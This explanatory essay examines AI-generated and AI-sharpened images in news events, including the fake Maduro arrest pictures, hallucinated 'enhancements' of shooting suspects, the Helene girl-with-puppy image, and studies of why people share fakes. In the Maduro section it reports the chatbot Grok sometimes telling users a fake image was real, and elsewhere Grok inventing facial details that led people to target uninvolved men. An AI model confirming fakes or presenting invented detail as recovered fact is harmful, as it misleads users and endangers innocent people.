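Madonna posted the picture on Valentine's Day, after the scam had begun. She had almost 19 million Instagram followers at the time, according to Greek City Times (2023). In her message, which Protothema's *Turkish quake* reproduces, she gave the death toll and recommended donating to Ahbap, a Turkish aid group. She put the picture beside others of the devastation and did not mention that it was synthetic. It is unclear whether she knew, so she may have been a sincere sharer or an indifferent one.

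Some Greek users called the picture a documentary photo of Greek moral superiority over the Turkish "enemy" and proposed it as photo of the year, according to Res Publica's *How deepfakes can trigger political uncertainty*. Kotridis can hardly have wanted it to be read that way. His wording may have made the mistake a little easier. Greek City Times translates his caption as "I made this image", but Protothema gives it as "I created this photo", and a reader who saw only that sentence could have taken him for the photographer.

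### An arrest without a photograph

The pictures of Nicolás Maduro's capture filled an information gap. On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had seized the Venezuelan leader in Caracas, but for hours nobody outside the operation had a photograph of him in custody.

Within 20 minutes of the announcement, a man in Spain who goes by the name Ian Weber posted on X an AI-generated image of Nicolas Maduro being detained. AFP (2026) interviewed him and saw a screenshot of his request to Nano Banana Pro, which read, in translation, "Nicolas Maduro detained by American assault forces. Put granular photo." Before posting the image, Weber cropped out the visible mark of Gemini, the Google service he had used.

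Weber later told AFP that he only wanted to find out whether an account with fewer than 78 followers could make a picture go viral, and that he never intended to claim it was the first picture of Maduro's detention. But in his prompt he had asked for grain, which makes a picture look like a hurried news photograph, and he had removed the mark that would have identified it as AI-generated. Two days later he admitted in a reply beneath the post that he had used AI, but hardly anyone noticed, and fact-checkers had already exposed the picture. He seems to have wanted attention and not to have minded fooling strangers. That makes him closer to a deliberate deceiver than to an open-maker like Kotridis, although he showed no sign of wanting to influence Venezuelan politics.

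Many posts from other people soon called the picture the first photo of Maduro in custody, a claim Weber says he never made. Some users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, whether the picture was real, and it sometimes answered yes. The conservative activist Benny Johnson posted the picture on Facebook, and PolitiFact counted 14,000 shares of his post.

Several other fakes circulated at the same time. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, found that a single Spanish-language post of a picture of Maduro with US troops had 2.6 million views, and that another picture, showing him in white pyjamas aboard a cargo plane, had more than 4.6 million. The plane in the second picture had two rows of passenger windows. A Polish member of the European Parliament and the official account of the Portuguese party Chega were among those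 who shared images of the arrest. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, identified at least seven manipulated or synthetic visuals with more than 14 million views in total, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1333* (2026). View counts measure how often a post appeared on a screen, not how many people believed it.

Fact-checkers could trace several pictures to Google's tools because those tools add an invisible watermark, SynthID. PolitiFact found it in uncropped copies of Weber's picture. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) describes a harder case, a widely shared version that looked like a photograph of a television screen with a news ticker. The detector found the watermark only in small areas of a cleaner copy. The fact-checkers thought that a date stamp and added grain might have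 weakened the signal.

In a report held by the AI Incident Database, a NewsGuard analyst said that many of these visuals were harder to expose because they did not drastically distort the facts. US agents really had taken Maduro away, but the visuals got details wrong. Weber's picture, for instance, added only false details to what viewers already knew from the news, such as soldiers in fatigues, which the agents in authentic photographs were not wearing.

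Later that day Trump released a photograph of Maduro in a grey tracksuit with his eyes covered. AFP reports that Weber's picture continued to spread, though nobody seems to have measured whether its spread slowed. This suggests that people weren't sharing the fakes only because they lacked a real picture. Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated 'Maduro in detention' image as real* (2026) documents that in March several Taiwanese news outlets published another AI image from January, which showed Maduro in a solitary cell. The outlets had no photograph to go with their new claim that he shouted in the night that he was Venezuela's president, and the old image matched it well enough.

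### Making a real picture clearer

People also alter real pictures that are too unclear to show what viewers want to see. On 10 September 2025, someone shot and killed the activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The FBI published grainy surveillance pictures of a man in a cap and sunglasses and asked the public to help identify him. X users asked Grok to sharpen the pictures.

The results did not resemble one another. CBS News reported that one showed a man who looked much older than the 22-year-old police later arrested. PolitiFact found that Grok produced a lookalike of Maduro after another request for better quality. The Washington County sheriff's office in Utah posted a sharpened version as a "much clearer image of the suspect" and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) compared that version with the FBI's original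 and found a watch the man had not been wearing, a meaningless symbol on his cap and an extra person behind him.

The FBI had asked people to recognise a suspect, but users had been studying an AI-generated face. After the arrest, they compared that face with the suspect's police photograph. The ears and mouth did not match, and many concluded that the FBI had caught the wrong man.

After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, users asked Grok to "unmask" the agent from a frame of eyewitness video. Sharpening a blurred face at least starts from partly visible features, but the agent's mask hid them completely. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details and can produce a clear picture that is useless for identifying anyone.

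NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the invented face circulated with the name Steve Grove, whose origin was unclear, and that people turned their anger on at least two men with that name. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and the other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, and neither had anything to do with the shooting. According to AFP, NewsGuard found four AI-generated falsehoods about Good's death with 4.24 million views in total.

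On 24 January, federal immigration officers in the same city shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Bystanders filmed it, but their footage of the moment before the shots was blurred, and an AI-sharpened frame soon spread widely. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, observed that the AI's errors appeared as crisp detail exactly where the original was blurred. One officer had no head in the sharpened frame. A boot at the edge had become something like a jagged rock, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026).

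The most damaging detail in the altered frame was the object in Pretti's right hand, which verified video shows was a phone. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) describes the altered object as resembling a handgun, while an AFP fact-check (2026) calls it still blurred. Both descriptions fit a dark shape that viewers interpreted according to what they had heard. The Department of Homeland Security had said that Pretti approached officers with a pistol, and some users took the picture as confirmation.

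People who condemned the shooting used the same frame. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor in a speech demanding that the administration answer for the killing. A spokesperson then told AFP that staff had not realised it had been "slightly edited" (AFP, *'Misrepresent reality'*, 2026). Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, had called it a "deeply troubling image", and when someone objected that AI had generated it, she replied that there was a difference between a photo and an image.

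A user who asks AI software for a sharper frame may sincerely believe that it recovers what the camera saw. That user is then the first person misled by the synthetic image. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University told CBS News that people tend to think of machines as less biased than strangers online, which would help explain why so many trusted the results. A disclosure such as "enhanced with AI" may not help much, since it can sound like a recommendation.

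### How the context goes missing

Few of the people who believed these pictures saw the first post. A picture had usually been copied several times before it reached them, and information can be lost with each copy. The full sequence has five steps.

1. *The maker posts the picture and discloses what it is.* The disclosure may be in the caption, a platform label or a mark on the picture. Sometimes the only clue is the account itself. One video of Venezuelans celebrating Maduro's fall, which Elon Musk reposted, came from a TikTok account that had earlier made AI fan art of the cartoon *The Powerpuff Girls*, as Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR.
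2. *Someone downloads it or takes a screenshot.* The copy contains the picture, but the caption, the account's history and the platform's label stay behind. The creator of another celebration video labelled it as AI on TikTok, where it drew more than 13 million views. DW's *These fakes are circulating about Venezuela* (2026) found it on Instagram as supposedly real footage, with a further 4.5 million.
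3. *Someone adds a new caption.* After an earthquake off Northern California in December 2024, users posted a video of a huge wave and claimed that it had hit the coast. There had been no tsunami, and the original on YouTube carried a notice about altered or synthetic content, according to VERA Files' *Video of Northern California tsunami A.I. generated* (2025).
4. *A person or office that others trust shares it.* Followers of a sheriff's office or a senator have reason to assume that somebody has checked. They are now judging the sharer's reliability more than the picture's.
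5. *A news organisation uses it.* The cable channel MS NOW aired a portrait of Pretti that AI had altered, with broader shoulders. It told the fact-checking site Snopes that it had taken the picture from the internet without realising this, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026).

By the fifth step, it can be impossible to trace an image back to its maker. After the Afghan earthquake of August 2025, MailOnline said its two false pictures came from an established Afghan news website. The Afghan broadcaster Shamshad News had posted them on X within hours of the earthquake, but Full Fact could not establish whether it got them from somebody else. Each newsroom could identify the one before it, but nobody could identify a photographer, so nobody can tell whether the maker ever disclosed how the pictures were made.

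Many pictures don't go through every step, or go through them in a different order. Weber left out the disclosure. Kotridis's picture reached a swindler before it reached Madonna. The sheriff's picture is an exception because the disclosure survived. PolitiFact noticed that it still had Grok's watermark when the office posted it, so the staff either missed the watermark or did not understand what it meant.

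### Two old videos and two new earthquakes

A video of falling towers went through much the same process as the image of the buried child in Tibet, although its maker probably did not use generative AI. On 24 June 2026, two earthquakes struck Venezuela within about a minute. The next day, an X user posted a clip of two tower blocks crashing into each other. Payne (2026) identified it as fake in *FAKE Video Shows Two Towers Crashing Into Each Other During Venezuela Earthquakes*. Soch Fact Check (2026) traced the clip to an October 2023 YouTube video whose title described it as an earthquake simulation in Teardown, a video game where players can demolish buildings.

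According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, the account that first posted the video of the buried child had "AI" in its name, and the original post called the AI child Little Potato. Anyone who read that post could have known the child was not real.

| | Falling towers | Buried child |
|---|---|---|
| First known post | YouTube, 2 October 2023 | Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), 18 November 2024 |
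| How the maker disclosed it | The title called it a simulation and named the game | The maker stated that it was AI-generated |
| Time until the earthquake | Nearly 33 months | 50 days |
| Other uses before the earthquake | A Russian advertisement for bunkers in 2024; a lesson on soil types in 2025 | None that fact-checkers report |
| Caption after the earthquake | A few seconds had devastated Venezuela; how terrible Judgment Day would be | Prayers for the people of the disaster area |
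| Known reach | Over 5.5 million views for one post on X | Tens of thousands of shares, comments and likes |

In both cases the earthquake was real and the maker was open about the picture, but other people falsely linked the picture to the earthquake. Newsgd notes that the maker of the buried-child video had not connected it to any earthquake. The people who added prayers may not have meant to either, but a viewer who saw a trapped child under a prayer for Tibet could hardly avoid taking the child for a victim of the earthquake there. Neither picture had any obvious sign that it came from somewhere else.

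The clip of the towers also shows the limits of detection software. Payne and Soch Fact Check both ran it through a detector from the company Hive, which rated it 98.6% and 97.2% likely to be AI-generated. If the YouTube title is accurate, the detector was wrong about how the clip was made, though both fact-checkers were right that it did not show Venezuela. A measure aimed only at generative AI would either miss such a clip or catch it by misclassifying it.

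Generative AI shortened the wait for a suitable image. The towers had existed for almost three years before the Venezuelan earthquakes made them useful, and somebody had to remember or find them. Weber had a picture of a specific man in a specific predicament in under 20 minutes.

These histories partly fit the earlier research on rumor. In Allport and Postman's experiments, people lost details a few at a time as they retold what they had heard. The captions on the towers changed more abruptly. Someone dropped the words "earthquake simulation" altogether, and each later user wrote a caption for their own purpose, such as selling bunkers or teaching geology. Once somebody had written one that suited the new earthquake, people also copied it. A post on X quoted by Payne and an Urdu post on Facebook quoted by Soch Fact Check have almost the same sentences about Venezuela and Judgment Day. Short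 statements lasted well in the studies of spoken rumor, so this copying is to be expected.

However, an AI "enhancement" can change the picture, much as the retelling moved the drugstore to the corner. A model that gives a suspect a watch has replaced an unclear detail with a common one, and the watch looks as certain as everything else in the picture.

### One day in Google Earth

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its map of satellite and aerial photographs. Users could zoom in on any place, tap "create image" and type what they wanted to see there. TechCentral.ie's *Google disables AI tool for Google Earth after 24 hours* (2026) explains that the tool built its pictures on real satellite, aerial and 3D data for the location. Google suggested harmless uses, such as showing Pompeii before the eruption. A "refine" button could make an unconvincing scene more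 realistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) specifically criticized this feature.

Reporters tested Google's AI satellite image tool by generating images of disasters. In *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that NPR easily made images of fires on Kharg Island, where Iran has a major oil terminal, and of a flood around the US Capitol. A journalist at 404 Media made one of a blast crater in Los Angeles, according to Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026). Google withdrew the tool the day after launching it, saying that professionals had found good uses for it but that people were also sharing screenshots of images that appeared to break the company's rules.

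Google also pointed out that the generated pictures carried a watermark and had never appeared to other users in the main Google Earth view, as Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports. Somebody browsing the map would therefore not come across a crater that isn't there. But these safeguards do little for a person who sees a screenshot on social media and has no reason to run it through a detector. The best-documented pictures came from reporters' own tests, so the episode is better evidence of what the tool could do than of how many people it misled.

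People had already made such fakes with separate tools. Early in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian media published satellite images of a damaged US base in Bahrain that appeared to combine Google Earth pictures with damage generated by Google's AI. Real satellite images later showed different damage to the base. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that combining both steps in one tool would make such fakes more common.

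Unlike an ordinary image generator, this tool was inside Google Earth, which investigators use to check suspicious pictures, partly by comparing roads, roofs and riverbanks. Henk van Ess, the researcher who first wrote about the danger, objected that Google was now producing fakes "inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true". If someone in the flooded town had used the tool to draw the bridge in ruins, a careful neighbour could have compared the screenshot with the map and found every street in the right place.

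## Why people share these images, even after learning they are synthetic

A synthetic image can spread even when many viewers recognize it as fake. Hurricane Helene struck the southeastern United States in late September 2024 and killed more than 200 people. One of the most widely shared pictures afterwards showed a crying girl in a boat, clutching a wet puppy. Viewers soon pointed out malformed limbs and strange blurring. Some people who had posted the picture then took it down, but others kept it up despite hearing the same objections.

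### The girl with the puppy

Nobody has established who made the picture. *Recent hurricanes devastated U.S. communities, but this isn't an authentic photo* (O'Rourke, 2024) reports that at least three versions circulated, with different boats, clothes and dogs. The earliest copy VERIFY could find was posted on X on 1 October by a user who often shares conservative content, according to *Viral images of a crying girl clutching a puppy during Hurricane Helene*. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* names a pro-Trump forum, Patriots.win, as the apparent origin.

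On the evening of 2 October, the conservative writer Buzz Patterson posted a copy on X with the words "Our government has failed us again". The activist Laura Loomer shared his post and added "so sad". Futurism noticed that both had used a cropped version that hid one of the clearest flaws, the girl's misshapen fingers.

The next day Senator Mike Lee of Utah posted the picture with the words "Caption this photo". Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, also posted it, writing that it was seared into her mind and that her heart hurt. X users then added a community note warning that the image was probably AI-generated. Huo (2024) reports in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* that Lee deleted his post. Kremer told her critics that she didn't know where the photo had come from "and honestly, it doesn't matter". She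 wrote that people were going through much worse, and that she was leaving the picture up because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through". Her post was still there when Lead Stories checked on 8 October.

404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* describes Kremer as knowing the image was fake and not caring, but she said that she did not know where it came from, so she may still have thought it could be real. In both cases she was an indifferent sharer, because she at least had reason to suspect the image was fake and kept it up for what it expressed. Lee is harder to classify, because his caption does not show whether he believed the picture was real, and a senator has reason to delete an embarrassing post either way.

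### Sympathy, appeals and complaints

People used the same picture of the girl to express different things. A Facebook user wrote "Dear God, help our babies and their families!", according to the New York Post's *AI ‘deepfakes’ of Hurricane Helene victims circulate on social media* (2024). Others proposed the picture for a Pulitzer Prize, which suggests they thought a photographer had taken it. Patterson used it to blame the government. Audacy's *AI 'deepfakes' of Hurricane Helene victims circulate on social media* mentions many posts claiming that Ukraine or illegal immigrants were getting more money than the hurricane's victims.

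Accounts of the typical sharer differ. VERIFY found that people shared the picture primarily to criticise the government, while Audacy, citing Virginia Tech, describes thousands of "well-meaning people". Neither gives a count of captions. Both descriptions could fit many of the same people, since one caption can combine sympathy, an appeal for help and a political complaint.

Digital Camera World quotes a post that described the girl as a victim of Hurricane Helene, called the scene heartbreaking, and wrongly claimed that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had spent all its money on relocating migrants. The sympathy and complaint are explicit, but the appeal for help is only implied, since someone angry that the money went elsewhere presumably wants it to go to the victims.

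A Threads post that O'Rourke examined combined an explicit appeal with a vague complaint. The text over the picture began "Heartbreaking", asked for prayers for North Carolina and Tennessee, and ended "Don't act like you didn't see this." That last sentence could be a rebuke to the government, the news media or anyone about to scroll past. A researcher who assigned the post a single purpose would miss much of what it expressed.

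SaportaReport observed that the image of the girl and her puppy made some people angry at a slow government response, even though it shows them on their way to safety in a rescue boat. Viewers who saw neglect in it must have got that idea from the caption or from what they already believed.

### What four motives predict

Four motives could explain why people share such pictures, apart from mistaking them for photographs. Only some of these motives require the sharer to believe the image, so how sharers react to a community note should depend on their motive.

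| Motive | Does the sharer have to believe the image? | Likely reaction to learning that it is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention: the sharer has not considered whether it is accurate | No, but only because the question has not come up | Regrets sharing it |
| Interest: it would be worth knowing if it were true | The sharer must think it could be true | Loses interest |
| Helping or warning others | Yes for a warning; not necessarily for an appeal | Withdraws the warning but may keep the appeal |
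| Expressing emotion or loyalty | No | May keep it up |

### Not thinking about accuracy

MIT News' *A remedy for the spread of false news?* describes a 2021 study in which Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues tested whether inattention leads people to share false news. In one experiment, they showed 1,015 Americans 36 news stories, half of them false, each with a headline, a first sentence and a picture. Participants considered sharing 37.4% of the false stories that suited their politics, although they judged only 18.2% of them to be accurate. Yet most participants said it was very important to share only accurate news.

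They may not have meant it, or they may have meant it but not been thinking about accuracy when they decided what to share. A second experiment, with 1,507 people, tested these two explanations. Half of the participants first rated the accuracy of a single nonpolitical headline.

| | Would share true stories | Would share false stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 33% | 28% | 5 points |
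| After rating one headline | 34% | 22% | 12 points |

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains that a reminder about accuracy should have no meaningful effect on people who knowingly share falsehoods, since they have already decided that accuracy does not matter. The six-point fall therefore suggests that some participants hadn't thought about accuracy. In an earlier experiment with COVID-19 headlines, reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, the same kind of reminder nearly tripled the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. But in the 2021 experiment, people who saw the reminder would still have shared most of the false stories they would have shared without it.

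A final experiment, with 710 people, produced the best available estimate of how many sharers are sincere and how many are indifferent. Some participants had to judge each story's accuracy before deciding whether to share it. They would share about 15 in 100 false stories, compared with about 30 in 100 for the other participants. Pennycook and Rand's team attributed the difference to inattention. Of the remaining 15, participants believed about 10 and recognised about 5 as false. By this estimate, inattention explains roughly 50% of the original 30, mistaken belief 33% and knowing sharing 16%.

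The last figure is probably too low. Someone who has just told a researcher that a story is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, and would then be counted as inattentive. The stories were also ordinary political news, and participants only said what they would do. The proportions could be different for an image of a crying child in the week of a hurricane.

A 2026 study of Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, also supports the importance of belief. Readers were more willing to share the false claims they had misjudged as true. Ambiguous sources or numbers made no detectable difference to their willingness to share. But readers had to judge each claim before saying whether they would share it, which may have made them pay more attention to accuracy than usual.

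Inattention could explain Kremer's original post, but not why she left it up. By then, her critics had made her consider the question that a reminder is meant to raise.

### Worth sharing if true

People also share things they have thought about and still doubt. Sacha Altay and colleagues asked participants how accurate various news stories were, how interesting each would be if it were true, and how likely they were to share it. Both qualities made people more willing to share. Participants rated the false stories as less accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true, so interest could partly make up for a false story's lower credibility.

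Suppose someone in the flooded town receives a picture of the bridge lying in the river. They think there is a 40% chance that it is real and would rate it 10 out of 10 for interest if it were. Multiplying the two gives a score of 4. A picture of a wet street that is certainly real but rates only 2 out of 10 for interest scores 2. The recipient might reasonably forward the bridge picture, perhaps with "is this true?" above it. If someone then proves that the picture is synthetic, the chance that it is real falls to zero, and so does its score.

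This motive fits the pictures of Nicolás Maduro's arrest, any of which would have been remarkable as the first photograph of him in custody. It fits the picture of the girl with the puppy less well, because that picture contained almost no news. People already knew that families had lost their homes, and VERIFY found that the posts didn't include the girl's name or where or when the picture was taken.

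The image fit well with what many people already thought. Jacob Goebel of Ohio State University and colleagues questioned the common explanation that false information spreads because it is surprising. According to PsyPost, their results suggest that agreement with the sharer's beliefs may matter more. A picture of a suffering child would not surprise someone who was sure that the government had abandoned the flooded towns, but it would seem to confirm that belief.

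### Helping and warning others

People who want to warn others can be justified in sharing something doubtful because, as in Port Jervis, a missed warning can do far more harm than a false alarm. Someone could forward an AI-generated video of a wildfire approaching a suburb for this reason. The reason applies only while they think the fire might be real, so it does not explain keeping the video up after they learn that it is not.

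The flood had already happened and the posts did not say where the girl was, so sharing her picture could not warn anyone or help anyone rescue her. People who wanted to help could only hope that the picture would bring prayers, money or attention to real victims, and some of them may have thought it didn't matter for that purpose whether she existed.

People can feel the wish to help even if they live far from a disaster. Huang, Starbird and colleagues (2015) interviewed people about their social media use after the Boston Marathon bombing. They concluded that emotional closeness to the event, which people can feel from far away, influenced how they looked for information and passed it on. Interviews can show how people explain their own behaviour, but they can't measure how much feeling close to an event increases sharing. No experiment appears to have isolated the wish to help as a reason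 for sharing AI-generated disaster images.

Some evidence suggests that such images can hurt the cause they are meant to help. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans. In the third, 1,494 people read an appeal for climate action, either alone or with a realistic AI-generated picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane. They then rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices for the climate on a seven-point scale.

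| What participants saw | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 |
| Text and picture, which they took for a photograph | 4.9 |
| Text and picture, which they thought was AI-generated or were unsure about | 4.3 |
| Text and picture, with a label stating that AI had created it | 4.6 |

The picture barely raised willingness to pay more for petrol among people who believed it, and willingness was half a point lower among those who doubted it. The difference between the labelled picture and the text alone was too small to rule out chance. Bünzli and Eppler did not assign people to believe or doubt the unlabelled picture, so part of the half-point difference may have arisen because people who already disliked climate appeals were quicker to suspect a fake. Paying more for petrol is also different from giving to flood victims. Still, people who leave up an image they know is fake in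 order to help may put donors off.

AccuWeather's *Helene Hoaxes* gives two practical objections to the "who cares?" defence of sharing fakes. Attention is limited, so a popular fake can push down potentially life-saving posts from relief organisations and newsrooms. Platforms also pay some accounts for engagement, and almost none of those accounts give the money to charity.

### Emotion and loyalty

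Kremer's claim that the picture affected her regardless of its origin is psychologically plausible. In Bünzli and Eppler's third experiment, the disaster picture increased fear, sadness, guilt and despair by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with text alone. The estimated increase was almost the same among people who took the picture for a photograph (1.07), those who suspected AI or were unsure (1.10), and those who saw the label identifying it as AI-generated (1.11).

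A picture can affect people's emotions even if it does not look real. In the first experiment, with 534 people, a schematic image of a flooded city raised the same emotions by 0.69, compared with 1.05 for a realistic one.

Bünzli and Eppler did not measure sharing, and people can be moved by an image without sharing it. Most people share very little of what they see. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read posts about conflict between the sexes and between generations, some of them written to provoke emotion. On average, 6.8% of participants would have shared a given post about the sexes, and 14.9% would have shared one about generations. Emotion alone therefore cannot explain why one person posts the girl with the puppy and another, equally upset, does not.

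Loyalty may be part of the explanation. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University told Huo that AI images of this sort had become a way to signal support for a candidate, "almost like in a fandom kind of style". People who share an image for this reason may not be making a factual claim, so correcting it would miss the point. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about anger in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, drawing on more than a million Facebook links, about 44,500 tweets and two experiments with 1,475 people. They argue that outrage "need not be accurate to achieve its communicative goals". Someone can therefore post the image of the girl to express anger at FEMA even if they know she isn't real.

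People on both sides of politics share such images. In May 2024 tens of millions of people shared an AI-generated picture of a tent camp in Gaza, with some of the tents spelling out "All Eyes on Rafah". No real camp looks like that, so few of them can have mistaken it for a news photograph. They were taking a position and asking others to pay attention. According to the New York Post, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch objected that platforms had censored graphic material from people trying to raise awareness while this synthetic picture went viral.

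Elhosary and colleagues collected the first hundred relevant comments on each of 83 posts with AI visuals of the Los Angeles fires. They classed 81% of the 8,300 comments as treating the visuals as misleading, and many commenters felt deceived when they found out. But they also classed 35% of the comments as positive, so at least 1,334 comments, or 16%, must have been both. We would expect this overlap if a fair number of people recognised a fake and appreciated it anyway, though some may have been relieved that the scene was not real, and the two sets of judgments may not be wholly consistent.

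People who comment on these images do not necessarily share them, and Elhosary and colleagues call for research on whether disclosure changes people's willingness to share crisis images. Experiments such as *Labeling AI-generated media online* have tested labels on many kinds of misleading AI images, but the evidence that people knowingly share synthetic disaster images still consists mostly of cases like Kremer's.

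### Does "well-meaning" excuse too much?

404 Media largely dismisses sympathy as a motive. It argues that people who know the girl is synthetic keep sharing her image because it "captures a vibe that is useful to them politically". On this view, "well-meaning" is far too generous a description of someone who uses an imaginary child to accuse real officials of neglect. The label is also a convenient excuse, because anyone caught sharing a fake can claim to have posted it out of grief, and nobody can prove otherwise.

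Carelessness deserves blame too. It is reasonable to expect a party official with a large following to check a picture before posting it, and certainly to respond once others have checked it. Even when people mean well, sharing synthetic images can leave rescuers dealing with false reports and make people doubt photographs of real survivors.

Much of this is right, but people can be sincere without being fair or careful. Kremer may well have felt real grief, but that does not justify leaving the picture up without telling her followers it was probably synthetic. She could have kept her message and added a sentence saying so. Patterson may have sincerely believed both the picture and his complaint about the government, in which case he was both sincere and partisan.

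Knowing people's motives still helps predict what will change their behaviour. A reminder about accuracy might have stopped someone who was about to post the picture of the girl without thinking. The community note came too late for that, but it gave anyone who had believed the picture a reason to delete it. Neither measure does much to influence someone who has already decided that the picture's origin doesn't matter. A photograph of a real survivor, with a link to a relief fund, might have served Kremer's stated purpose just as well, although nobody seems to have tested whether people accept such a substitute.

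People who share these images for political reasons need a response to their underlying complaint as well as to the picture. Emily Vraga, who studies health communication at the University of Minnesota, gave Huo the example of misleading pictures of vaccination with enormous needles. Telling people that the real needle is much smaller is not very convincing, she said, because the picture is part of a larger story that vaccines are unnatural and dangerous. Similarly, someone who thinks FEMA gave the victims' money to migrants can accept that the girl has the wrong number of fingers and still believe everything else in the caption.

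## How common it is, who spreads it and what harm follows

Kremer's decision to leave up the image of the girl with the puppy can't show how many others do the same. The best available figures cover posts on every subject that users or fact-checkers have flagged as misleading, and they don't separate out synthetic crisis images.

### Counts of flagged posts

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) analysed 82,076 posts on X that users flagged as misleading between January 2023 and January 2025. Each had at least one Community Note that raters with differing views agreed was helpful. The researchers used a language model to mark posts as AI content if a note referred to AI. This identified 6,024 posts, or 7.33%. These include AI-written text and synthetic speech, although 87% had an image or a video.

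The accounts that posted AI content had fewer followers on average than those that posted other misleading content (596,041 against 881,884). A few celebrity accounts can greatly raise an average, so neither figure describes an ordinary user. Accounts that posted AI content also had fewer flagged posts each (1.44 against 2.43), which could fit people who were fooled once or, equally well, throwaway accounts. For about a third of the posts, Drolsbach and colleagues could estimate the poster's politics from the American public figures they followed. People who posted AI content leaned slightly further to the right.

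AI posts also spread further than other misleading posts. After controls for topic, tone, type of media, follower count and several other factors, they received about 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views.

All of this describes the people who wrote the posts. Other users reposted them more than 115 million times. Drolsbach and colleagues did not study those users, who probably include most of the sincere and indifferent sharers.

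Drolsbach and colleagues also describe AI posts as less believable than other misinformation, with 76.8% rated low for believability compared with 61.5%. But a language model gave these ratings after being told that users had flagged every post. People who saw the posts without that warning may have found them more convincing. Across the dataset, the least believable posts received the most likes, which is consistent with people often liking posts they do not believe.

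*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) extended the record to January 2026 with about 152,000 notes on images and videos, including notes that never got enough agreement to appear under a post. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) counts the articles that fact-checkers in its network publish each month. Articles about AI content made up a record share in December 2025 (EDMO, 2026) and a similar share the following June (EDMO, *FIFA World Cup 2026*, 2026).

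| Source | Period | Material | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and colleagues | January 2023 to January 2025 | 82,076 misleading X posts, with or without pictures | 7.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | January 2021 to January 2026 | 66,135 notes on images on X | 16.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | January 2021 to January 2026 | 86,131 notes on videos on X | 12.8% |
| EDMO | December 2025 | 1,605 European fact-checks | 15.7% |
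| EDMO | June 2026 | 1,361 European fact-checks | 15.4% |

The table's 7% and 16% don't show a rise, because the first row includes text-only posts, which lower the AI share. But Chrysidis and colleagues did find AI content increasing within their own data, often with a jump when a company released a new generator. AI images were also 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of flagged images as among flagged images in general.

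Real images and videos with false captions were still far more common, making up 60% of the flagged images and 76% of the videos. The European figures also vary with short-lived trends. EDMO attributes the increase in June mostly to AI-generated videos of football fans at the World Cup.

### What flagged posts leave out

The share of flagged pictures that are synthetic depends on what users notice and bother to report, so it doesn't show how common synthetic pictures are overall. Suppose people in the flooded town post 1,000 pictures overnight, of which 100 are synthetic, 100 are old photographs of other floods, and the rest are genuine. If users flag 10 synthetic pictures and 40 old ones, 20% of the flagged pictures are synthetic. If they flag 40 synthetic pictures and 10 old ones, the share is 80%. In both cases, 10% of all the pictures are synthetic.

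Drolsbach and colleagues' estimate of the AI share of flagged posts may be inaccurate. Their method relies on notes explicitly mentioning AI, but about 40% of the notes that Chrysidis and colleagues classed as concerning AI images never did, so the method could miss many of these posts.

The virality figures have a related weakness. The median time to a first note was 11.7 hours for AI images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images, possibly because users tend to notice AI images only after they have spread widely. If so, AI posts that few people saw would seldom enter the data, and AI images would look more viral than they are.

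Researchers can learn little about intent from flagged posts either, because the people who write notes judge the content. Chrysidis and colleagues also had to exclude posts that were no longer available. Such a dataset would include Kremer's post but not Senator Lee's, which he deleted. It would therefore tend to leave out people who corrected themselves, many of whom were probably sincere.

Researchers can better estimate prevalence by starting with everything a user would see. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, about a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and far fewer of the Instagram results did. The hashtags covered subjects such as health, history and Donald Trump, so the figure can't be applied to disasters.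 But researchers could use the same method to search for a storm's name during the storm.

### The Venezuelan earthquakes

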